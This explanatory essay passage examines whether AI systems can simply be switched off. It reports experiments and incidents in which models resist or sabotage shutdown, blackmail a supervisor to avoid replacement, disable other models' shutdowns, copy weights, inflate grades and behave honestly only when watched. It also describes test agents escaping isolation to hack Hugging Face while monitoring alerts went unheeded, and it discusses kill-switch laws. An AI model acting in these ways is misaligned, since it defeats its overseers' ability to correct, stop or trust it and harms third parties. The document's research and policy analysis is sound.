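Palisade had found that clearer instructions did not always eliminate resistance to shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own environment and agreed that those prompts worked less well than their own. They took this as further evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on wording. They did not test Grok 4, which had resisted the most in Palisade's experiments.

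Palisade told its critics that reinforcement learning was the most likely cause, and that survival behaviour and ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation". Developers reward models for completing tasks, so some models learn to put the task ahead of the instructions. Palisade's fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, describes models that "go hard" at tasks and are harder to interrupt as a result.

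Both explanations can be true, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is mainly ambiguous instructions, developers can fix much of it by writing clearer ones. If training has taught a model to prioritise finishing its task over obeying instructions, clearer wording may suppress the behaviour in one setting, but the tendency would remain and could show up in another.

Readers of the DeepMind post disagreed about how strange the original behaviour was. One compared it to hiding your pen during a maths quiz after the examiner has warned that someone may come to take it and that you should let them. The reader thought this would be odd even if nobody had said which instruction took priority. One of the investigators thought an escape room was a better comparison, because the problems were trivial and the shutdown notice was so sudden and dramatic that a player might well take it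 for part of the game. Gemini's reasoning gives this some support. Among the runs in which it failed to comply, it considered whether the notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of those without a prior warning and 89% of those with one.

Another reader's objection matters more for the "just unplug it" reply. The reader said that a model that resists shutdown because it would interrupt its task is doing what the theory of instrumental goals predicts, which never required a survival instinct. The investigator replied that it matters whether the goal comes from the prompt or from the model itself. If it comes from the prompt, a developer can add a rule that shutdown always comes first, and that would be much safer than a model with long-term goals of its own. The reader thought a machine could be just as dangerous if it worked out anew in each session that staying on was useful.

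The reader is right as far as the person at the switch is concerned, because a disabled switch is useless whatever the motive. But the investigator's distinction matters to whoever has to prevent the switch from being disabled again.

Thorstad thinks Palisade's results give little support to the claim that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe. Palisade studied one kind of task, with little at stake, and clearer instructions reduced resistance. He adds that the problem lay largely with Grok 4, one of thirteen models. That fits the results when the instruction to comply was in the user prompt, but it understates the problem overall, since o4-mini resisted in nearly a quarter of runs when the instruction was in the system prompt.

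### Blackmail in a simulated office

The maths test leaves some doubt about whether a model was trying to stay on or only to finish its task. An experiment that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which the model could read and send email at a fictional company, leaves less doubt. In the version Thorstad describes, Claude 4 inferred from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

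Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that, in 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80% each, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. These five were among 16 models in the experiment. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports that some models engaged in blackmail or leaking even after explicit instructions not to. The experiment therefore produced clear attempts to avoid shutdown, some of them against instructions, though those instructions concerned the methods a model might use.

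A reader cited one of Anthropic's control experiments against the DeepMind explanation. Anthropic removed the models' explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same priorities, leaving the replacement itself as the only conflict. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up. Some models didn't believe that the replacement would have the same priorities.

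Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that a later study by a Google DeepMind team traced the earlier findings of blackmail and similar conduct largely to prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. Without such language, the risk of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing, and the team said that business customers' prompts almost never contain it. This result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's control condition. Kahn does not say which models or scenarios the DeepMind team used, and a difference in either could account for the discrepancy. The safest conclusion is that the high rates apply to particular prompts and should not be used to estimate how often a model would do this at work.

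### Models that protect other models

In spring 2026, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported a related behaviour, which they called peer preservation. Kahn lists seven models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each acted as an assistant at a fictional company and was given a task that, if done faithfully, would lead to another model's shutdown. Nobody asked it to save the other model. The DeepMind team had blamed language stressing the importance of the goal, but Song told Kahn that these prompts contained none.

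*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication from later in 2026, describes the six scenarios. In two, the assistant graded work, and an honest grade would get the other model switched off. A third also gave it access to the shutdown settings. A fourth compared how the assistant behaved when it thought people were watching and when it thought they weren't. In the last two, it managed files on a server that was about to be shut down, and following the instructions meant losing the other model's weights.

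Potter and colleagues also varied the history between the two models. Records showed the other model as a trusted collaborator (trust score 9.5 out of 10), a middling one (5.2) or an uncooperative one (2.1). The researchers ran each combination 50 times.

All seven models protected the other model to some degree, even when it was uncooperative, but they protected a trusted collaborator more. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted collaborator in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. Some models inflated grades, and some behaved honestly only when they thought people were watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and sometimes trying to talk the user out of it. An open refusal also hinders a shutdown, but the operator knows about it and can do the job without the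 model.

These models were not trying to keep themselves running, so the result is only indirectly relevant to the fourth assumption. It is more relevant to whether people notice the danger in time. Eric Schmidt expected AI systems to control other AI systems, but if a supervising model inflated another model's grades, its human managers would have no reason to use the off switch.

#### Staying on for a colleague's sake

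The experiment also produced some ordinary self-preservation. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials when it was alone, and in 31% on average when it knew of another model. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its shutdown would leave the other model without a partner.

Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found a larger jump in a separate experiment with four models. When a model had to evaluate itself and faced a possible shutdown, mentioning another model raised the rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. The four models behaved differently, and Yang sorts their conduct into strategic resistance, refusal on moral grounds and full compliance. Companies that test each agent alone could easily miss such an effect, and many of them now run agents in groups.

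#### What the replication found

The replication covered five of the seven models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but the size of the effect was less consistent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got results that differed from their published ones when they re-ran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged set-up. The replicators suspect that Google had changed something behind the interface, but they can't check. These differences make it unwise to rely on the 99.7% figure.

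The replicators also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how much the models protected people and AI systems. Potter and colleagues had suggested that something like "AI solidarity" might explain the behavior, but this result makes that less likely. It fits better with a general reluctance to harm a colleague, which a model could learn from human writing or from its safety training. However, the replicators did not identify a mechanism, and Song told Kahn that her team did not know the cause either.

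There is also no simple trend with ability. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion weights, larger models generally showed less of the behaviour, but not at every step up in size. More reasoning before acting increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and had no consistent effect in Kimi K3.

Confusion does not explain all of the misconduct. In 99% of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts that showed misconduct, the replicators' classifier labelled the model's reasoning as both acknowledging the conflict with its instructions and giving a justification. But the classifier was itself a language model, as was the judge that scored some of the other behaviour. The replicators checked a sample of the judge's scores by hand.

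A further test followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. Its combined misconduct score barely changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but the model copied weights less often (down from 9.1 to 2.8) and more often behaved well only when observed (up from 0.7 to 5.0). A developer who tested only for copied weights would have thought that training had solved most of the problem.

### From test scenarios to systems in use

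Palisade Research says that most current research of this kind yields existence proofs, which show that a behaviour is possible in a particular set-up but reveal less about when and why it occurs. One genuine case is enough to refute the claim that no model would ever interfere with its own shutdown. But researchers can choose among countless prompts and settings, so a rate of 90% in a setting they selected for its conflict does not show how often that conflict arises in an office.

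Artificial scenarios can overstate or understate how much a model would resist a real shutdown. A model may resist more if it takes the shutdown notice for a puzzle, as Gemini's reasoning suggests, or behave better than it would in ordinary use if it recognises a safety test. Palisade expects behaviour to become a less reliable guide to motives as models get better at recognising their situation.

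Developers face the same difficulty when a model passes. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, on 3 September 2026 and expanded the alignment section six days later. The card now warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should also consider the remaining failures, the signs that the model could recognise tests, and the limits of monitoring. The same caution applies to DeepMind's perfect scores. Palisade's rates are for older models, and the companies have since released newer ones.

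There is less evidence from actual use. In 2025 Anthropic said that it had not seen this kind of misconduct in real deployments of Claude. Rogelberg also reports a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. The study found 698 cases, or about 1 in 258, in which a system acted against the user's intentions or took deceptive or covert action. This category is much broader than resisting shutdown, and Rogelberg doesn't say how many of the cases, if any, involved shutdown.

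Potter and colleagues tried to make the weight-copying scenarios more realistic by repeating them with software that companies use to run agents. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights. This weakens the objection that the behaviour depended on a laboratory interface, though the company and its files were still invented. Potter and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions to help one another in the Hugging Face incident, which was real.

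None of these experiments tested whether people could have stopped a model that was trying hard to avoid shutdown. Palisade put the shutdown script where the model could reach it and made the shutdown depend on the model's next command, while the researchers could end the run from outside at any time. The 97% sabotage rate in that setting is a reason to put the off switch somewhere the agent can't reach, and not to rely on the agent to press it. It doesn't measure how likely a company's off switch is to fail.

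## If the machine did not resist, what could still make it hard to stop?

In 2023 officials at the British Foreign Office invited the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut to discuss AI. One of their main questions was whether people could just unplug a system that became too dangerous. AI safety researchers usually answer that the system might have a reason to resist. In an essay he wrote afterwards, Sourbut instead described six properties that make a system hard to stop whatever its goals. He compared such systems partly to things that have no goals, such as wildfires and endemic diseases.

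| Property | A plain example | Assumption it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid gains in power | A flash flood reaches a village before anyone can leave | People notice the danger in time |
| Imperceptibility | A gas with no smell leaks into a house | People notice the danger in time |
| Redundancy | A website that runs from several cities stays up when one of them loses power | The switch reaches every copy |
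| Dependence | A bank is so large that its failure would ruin other firms | Someone is willing to act, and the cost is bearable |
| Defence | A factory's owners hire lawyers to fight a closure order | Someone is able to act, and the machine does not prevent it |
| Expansion | A weed spreads from one garden pond to a whole river | The switch reaches every copy |

The first two properties are closely related. People who see a fast change coming may be ready for it, and a slow change can go too far if nobody notices it. Sourbut adds that people may know exactly how powerful a system is and still not notice that it is doing harm.

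Engineers deliberately build in redundancy, which makes a system harder to stop by unplugging it. Sourbut, drawing on experience in software engineering, says that a design in which one failure can stop everything attracts devastating criticism. Engineers even plan for somebody pulling out a power cable, by accident or on purpose. A company that sells an AI service therefore pays to make sure that pulling one plug doesn't stop it. This redundancy is a bigger obstacle for an outsider with access to one building than for the company, which can send a stop command to all its machines.

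Sourbut counts legal protection and public relations as forms of defence, and a system's owners could provide both without the system doing anything. Expansion tends to bring other properties with it. Something that copies itself is hard to see at first, then grows quickly, and ends up with plenty of spare copies.

Sourbut thinks that enough of any one property on his list can make a system very hard to unplug. He doesn't say how much is enough, so the list is more useful as a set of questions about a particular system than as proof that people can no longer stop AI in general.

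### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was largely a failure of detection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses by running them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models lacked some of the safeguards in the versions customers use. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. About 1,200 agents had shared information on an improvised message board, and about 700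 took part in the attack.

The agents weren't trying to avoid being switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many had found the answer they needed days earlier but carried on because they misunderstood how OpenAI would mark the test, and the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, at about the time agents first got unapproved internet access, one of its teams noticed some of that access and saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. OpenAI's technical report says staff traced the activity to the test, and the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it.

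On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal software service. The next day staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and later replaced it with a rebuilt version. They restarted the security tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. The main break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July.

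Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system but says that the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitor alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its own network. Its investigators connected this to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and nearly eight weeks after the first sign of trouble in May. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

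Stopping the agents was easier than noticing them, but it took several steps. OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after the alert and blocked them from running on 20 July. Staff also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July they had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, and on 25 July they stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 29 July they found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests across the whole company by type of job or agent, which suggests that its staff had no quick way to do this in July.

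#### Would the new alarm have been enough?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been early enough to protect Hugging Face if the team had acted. But during its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the current system benefits from that work, its success on the July incident is weaker evidence that it would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

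An alarm also has to lead to a decision. The alarm on 27 June worked, and staff traced it to the right test, but they let the test continue. A test of hacking ability produces suspicious activity even when it goes to plan, which may have made the alert look less serious. OpenAI at first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models resorting to forbidden methods when a task was hard.

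OpenAI's new 30-minute rule should help here, because anyone who lets such a test continue will at least have to show that the alert was false. The company is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

The models' ability to do this was not a surprise either. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that expert assessments and tests of hacking skill had already led the research organisation Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. But nobody could tell from this general knowledge that a model was carrying one out that week.

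#### What the incident means for the retort

The incident supports part of the retort. Hundreds of persistent agents with strong hacking skills had got past several layers of security, but people shut them down by ordinary means once they decided to. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the agents acted on other companies' computers but their models ran on OpenAI's own, so OpenAI could end the attack without anyone else's help.

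But OpenAI had the same power throughout those eight weeks, and this did not protect Hugging Face. People who say "just unplug it" usually imagine that the person in danger can switch the machine off. Hugging Face could close the security holes, rebuild its machines and change its passwords, but it could not switch off agents running on another company's computers, and it didn't know whose agents they were.

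The two-day stop in July also shows a risk of restarting. OpenAI made more than the token changes that worried Bostrom, since staff blocked the route the agents had used to take control of the service. But the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the agents soon set up a new message board. Sourbut thought in 2023 that AI systems of the time were not sophisticated enough to build redundancy into themselves. Rebuilding a lost message board is only a small step towards that, but the agents did it without instructions from people.

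### When other people hold the files

The last version that OpenAI found was on the company's own computers, and staff were already looking for it. Finding every copy is much harder once other people have the weights.

Customers reach most commercial models over the internet, and the weights stay on computers the provider owns or rents. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights they publish. Anyone with suitable computers can download the weights and run the model without asking the developer again.

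During its investigation, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. The commercial providers could refuse because every request went through their systems, whereas the developer of GLM-5.2 had no part in what Hugging Face did with its copy. This was a good use of the model, but the developer would have been equally unable to block an attacker who had downloaded the same files.

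Nobody can reliably recall an AI model once its weights have been released. The developer can take down the official download page and withdraw the licence, and a court can order known users to delete their copies. But these steps don't remove copies that nobody has traced, and one surviving copy is enough to make more. Recalling a car is easier because the carmaker knows how many it sold and owners generally want the fault repaired, whereas someone who keeps the weights of a banned AI model may be keeping them because of the ban.

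By contrast, after the July incident OpenAI moved the weights of the affected models into restricted storage and removed the available copies from where its researchers had kept them. It could do this because it had never published the weights. If someone stole a set of weights, the developer would have the same problem recalling them as if it had published them.

A file does nothing until someone runs it, so a second way to limit a model is to limit access to computers. But a shortage of computers limits the scale of an attack more than it limits who can keep a model running. When a reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a small organisation could afford to investigate an attack in the same way, another replied that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's desktop-sized AI computers, could run GLM-5.2. Running seven hundred agents at once would take far more than that.

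OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. If someone used agents like these in an attack from their own machines, no AI company could end it as OpenAI did. The authorities would have to find the machines, or defenders would have to keep the agents out. Sourbut suggests that licensing and monitoring computer use might help, but thinks these measures would probably come too late if a self-copying system were already loose.

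### Who would switch off a popular product?

Sourbut also asks who "we" are in "can we just unplug it?" Most people who say "we can unplug it" mean that they expect somebody else to do it. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, but hardly any of them could switch it off. OpenAI's managers could order a shutdown, and its engineers could carry it out. The companies that rent computers to OpenAI could cut off the part of the service that runs on their machines. Governments could order companies within their reach to act, as some proposed laws would allow, but a government elsewhere might be able to do little more than block the website.

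The people able to shut the system down would also face objections from everyone who wants to keep using it. OpenAI experienced this on a small scale in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Most users had lost little in practical terms, since they could use the newer model instead. A hospital or payments company that had built its work around a model and had no replacement ready would have a much stronger reason to object.

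Sourbut had expected something like this. In 2023 he thought the most immediate obstacles to unplugging AI would come from the harm a shutdown would do to people who relied on it, perhaps as much emotionally as economically. He also noted that this harm always falls on somebody, who then has a reason to fight the shutdown. The people a shutdown protects may not know they were in danger. This makes the decision harder than a simple comparison of total harms and benefits, especially when experts disagree about how large the danger is.

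Companies do accept some setbacks for safety. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" for more testing, even though this slowed its own work. OpenAI also said that pausing training after the Hugging Face incident significantly set back its research. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, it restarted a large paused run on 28 August, after adding new safety and security requirements. Neither step took away a product customers were using.

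False alarms make a policy of always stopping more disruptive. If nine in ten severe alerts are false, an operator who always stops will interrupt the system ten times for every real incident. That may be acceptable for a laboratory test but far too disruptive for a service that hospitals use all day. Even when stopping would disrupt little, people may not do it. On 27 June, OpenAI could have stopped a test that no customer depended on, but its staff decided not to.

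Governments would have to work out who was responsible before they knew whom to order to stop. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times. Players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a cyberattack by a rogue AI. They first needed to know who was behind the attack, and they wanted a plan that officials had made beforehand.

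The real attack in July raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale. For several days, Hugging Face was investigating the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI didn't know that its own agents had carried it out. The companies worked this out by comparing notes, four days after Hugging Face's public announcement. Both wanted to find the answer and had no reason to fear each other. Two rival governments might take longer, or might each decide that the other had launched the attack on purpose.

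### Extreme options against a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a system spread around the world after people had missed every chance to stop it early. Vermeer considered three options and found serious problems with all of them.

The most destructive option was to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, the walls of a data centre might protect the computers inside, but the pulses could do enormous damage to the power grid and other equipment people would need to fight the AI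 and to survive. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

A second possibility was to shut down the internet, to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from working together. Hospitals, banks, traffic systems and armed forces all depend on the internet, so a shutdown would do severe harm. It would also be very hard, because engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and much of it lies outside the United States. Interfering with the systems that direct internet traffic might slow the AI down, but a capable one could find other routes. Vermeer thinks nobody could physically disconnect the whole network in time. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

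Vermeer's third option was to fight the AI with other AI. One kind of program would copy itself onto computers and use up the capacity the rogue system needed, and another would find and delete the rogue system. He considers this more promising and less destructive than the other options, but highly speculative. The second kind of program might need so much independence to succeed that people would lose control of it as well, while tighter limits might make it too weak to do its job.

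He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to reliably stop an AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should plan together beforehand and, above all, prevent such a crisis. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without thinking enough about how they would work.

In his study, Vermeer assumed an AI that threatened humanity and was already spreading around the world, or likely to. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better wherever people could identify specific targets. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that the world could still shut down such an AI at the last minute, but it doesn't show that a company would struggle to stop a model on its own servers.

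Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, but the companies that run them know which ones and can stop the models in all of them. The problem that Vermeer studied begins when copies run on machines that the developer does not control. Vox moves too quickly from the first situation to the second. It notes that the models run in several data centres, then says that a rogue AI would copy itself to avoid shutdown, so stopping it might mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

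### Large data centres with few owners

Sceptics can fairly say that this is hard for a large model to do. The most advanced AI systems depend on huge numbers of specialised chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. Nobody can hide such a building for long, and a few companies own most of them. A computer virus can survive unnoticed on millions of ordinary laptops, but a leading model would run very slowly on a laptop, if it ran at all. On this view, such models should be easier to stop than most software.

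Vermeer's study gives this argument some support. A rogue AI would probably have to gather computing power from many scattered machines and get past their defences, while the people fighting it could use whole data centres. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also fit the sceptics' view, because they depended on computers that OpenAI could turn off.

The small number of suppliers could also make new kinds of switch possible. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. An AI system that had escaped to other data centres could not use their chips without one. Versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank says that they would need to be made harder to bypass, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build the mechanism into every such chip.

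The sceptics' argument is strongest for training new models and running very large numbers of copies. It's weaker for keeping one existing model running, which takes much less equipment, and models of a given ability tend to become cheaper to run over time. How much protection the size of data centres offers therefore depends on how much computing power a dangerous model would need to do harm, which may be far less than its developer used to create it.

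People also can't tell what is happening inside a data centre by seeing it from the road. OpenAI knew where its computers were throughout June and July. An operator has to identify the dangerous agents before it can stop them without cutting off the building's other customers.

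## What would a kill switch required by law do?

People who say "just unplug it" assume that a working off switch exists. Several politicians now want the law to ensure that one does. Their proposed "kill switch" is more complicated than the name suggests. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that under the main bill in Congress, a company would stop a rogue system by disabling or slowing a number of technical processes.

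### Earlier rules in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run an electricity grid. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because a program that controls machinery can do harm if it stops halfway through a movement. Article 14 is written for a person overseeing one system, and it doesn't require the developer of a general-purpose model to be able to stop every copy.

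California came close to requiring a kill switch in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million of computing power. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. That meant stopping the training, and stopping the model and any modified versions that the developer controlled. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have had to be able to cut off a customer's models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

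### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to a company that runs such a system, offers it to others as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

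The $100 million is calculated at the "prevailing" price of cloud computing, so a model could drop out of the bill's scope as computing gets cheaper, without becoming any safer. SB 1047 used prices at the start of training instead. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct this, because the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions every year.

A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

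- stop the model from producing responses;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The company could use these powers whenever it liked. The Secretary could order it to use them only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

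Under the bill, the government could act only after an incident, but the incident need not have hurt anybody. Unintended conduct counts if it kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. Sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that the developer and operator did not intend also counts. The government could therefore act on an early sign of trouble if someone noticed it. Summaries of the bill often get this condition slightly wrong. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, describes a power over models that pose a catastrophic risk, while Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes one over models that cause catastrophic harm.

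The bill sets no deadline in hours for stopping a model. The company must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has obeyed the order, and officials must then check. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day in fines. A company that only just meets the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could not keep defying the order for long. But a company that earns $20 billion a year makes about $55 million a day, and could pay the maximum fine with little more than a third of that. The Attorney General could also take the company to court.

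#### Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

The bill's sponsors cite the break-in as the reason to pass it, but it's unclear whether the emergency power would have applied. The definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could argue that an attack on another company's computers is no longer part of a test. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the bill never defines "structured testing", and point out that the company had not yet offered the model to anybody or earned anything from it.

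There is a good reason for the exception. Researchers provoke models into sabotaging shutdowns to study the behaviour, as Palisade did, and without an exception each experiment might count as an emergency. A narrower exception, covering only tests that stay inside the developer's own systems, would protect that research, and an escape would still count as an emergency.

A required kill switch mostly couldn't stop copies of a model that other people hold. A company has to be able to stop its own service, and a company that only publishes a model's weights doesn't run one. The Secretary must consider how developers release weights when updating the definitions, but a new definition would not let anyone stop a copy on someone else's computer. Lieu has based his case for urgency on models whose weights are private. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu,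 2026), he says that "advanced closed-weight models" are already hacking other companies.

### A senator's button and a governor's order

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, wants a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the United States. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), his AI Emergency Button Act would let the companies decide whether to use it. That avoids giving the government a new power over them, but a victim like Hugging Face would still depend on the company whose system was attacking it to shut that system down.

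On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, so the Senate never voted on the bill. According to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul told reporters that Congress should hear from people in the industry and debate the rules before imposing any. He offered a committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy rejected it as another delay.

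Kennedy had not expected much help from his own party. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators in both parties did not expect any AI bill to move that month. Mark Warner, a Democrat, said Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". Lieu says 86% of voters want companies to be able to shut their systems down, though he doesn't name the poll.

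Newsom returned to the idea two days after Paul's objection. His executive order of 18 September revives parts of the bill he had vetoed, Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order assigns the work to the state's Government Operations Agency, according to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). In it, Newsom asks experts to consider requiring a kill switch and independent audits, but he doesn't make any company build a switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

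Newsom named four advisers on 23 September. The announcement, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), lists two proposals under consideration. One would require companies to develop an emergency shutoff for the most capable ("frontier") models. The other would place independent inspectors inside the companies to check their safety tests. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor may have to decide what to do with the advice.

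| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | Newsom's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Those that took over $100 million of computing, from companies earning $500 million or more from them | "Advanced" models sold in the US | Frontier models, if a rule follows |
| What companies must be able to do | Stop responses, cut off some or all users, shut down | Shut the model down | Nothing yet |
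| Who may order a stop | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | The company | Undecided |
| How fast | "As soon as practicable" | No time limit reported | Undecided |
| Copies held by others | Mostly out of reach | No provision reported | Undecided |
| Status | Went to a House committee; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first | Blocked on 16 September | Experts advising since 23 September |

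### What people can already switch off

The American government has already forced leading models offline without any of these laws. Lieu recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. Officials had concluded that the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu argues that the episode proves a new law is necessary, because the government had to improvise with a trade rule whose only options were inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world".

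The episode also gives the retort more support than Lieu acknowledges. Officials decided that two commercial models were too dangerous, and the models went offline even though customers were using them. That is better evidence than a pause in training that someone will act. But it is not evidence of what would happen with a model that resists shutdown, and the next government might not be as willing to act.

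Companies' own procedures can be faster than anything in the bills. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff pause suspicious activity by default, while the Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to learn of an incident, consult two other officials and make a formal determination. But OpenAI can change its own rule, for example when a product launch is running late. A law could make the best company procedures a minimum for everyone, though the AI Kill Switch Act requires only the ability to stop and has no equivalent of the 30-minute rule.

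#### Chips that need a licence

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed licensed chips, which would put part of the switch in the hardware. If licences expired after a few weeks, a chip would stop unless the issuer renewed its licence, so the issuer could stop it without having to get a command through. A jet ski, one of Lieu's examples of a machine with a kill switch, works on a similar principle. A cord ties the rider to the switch, so the engine cuts out if the rider falls off.

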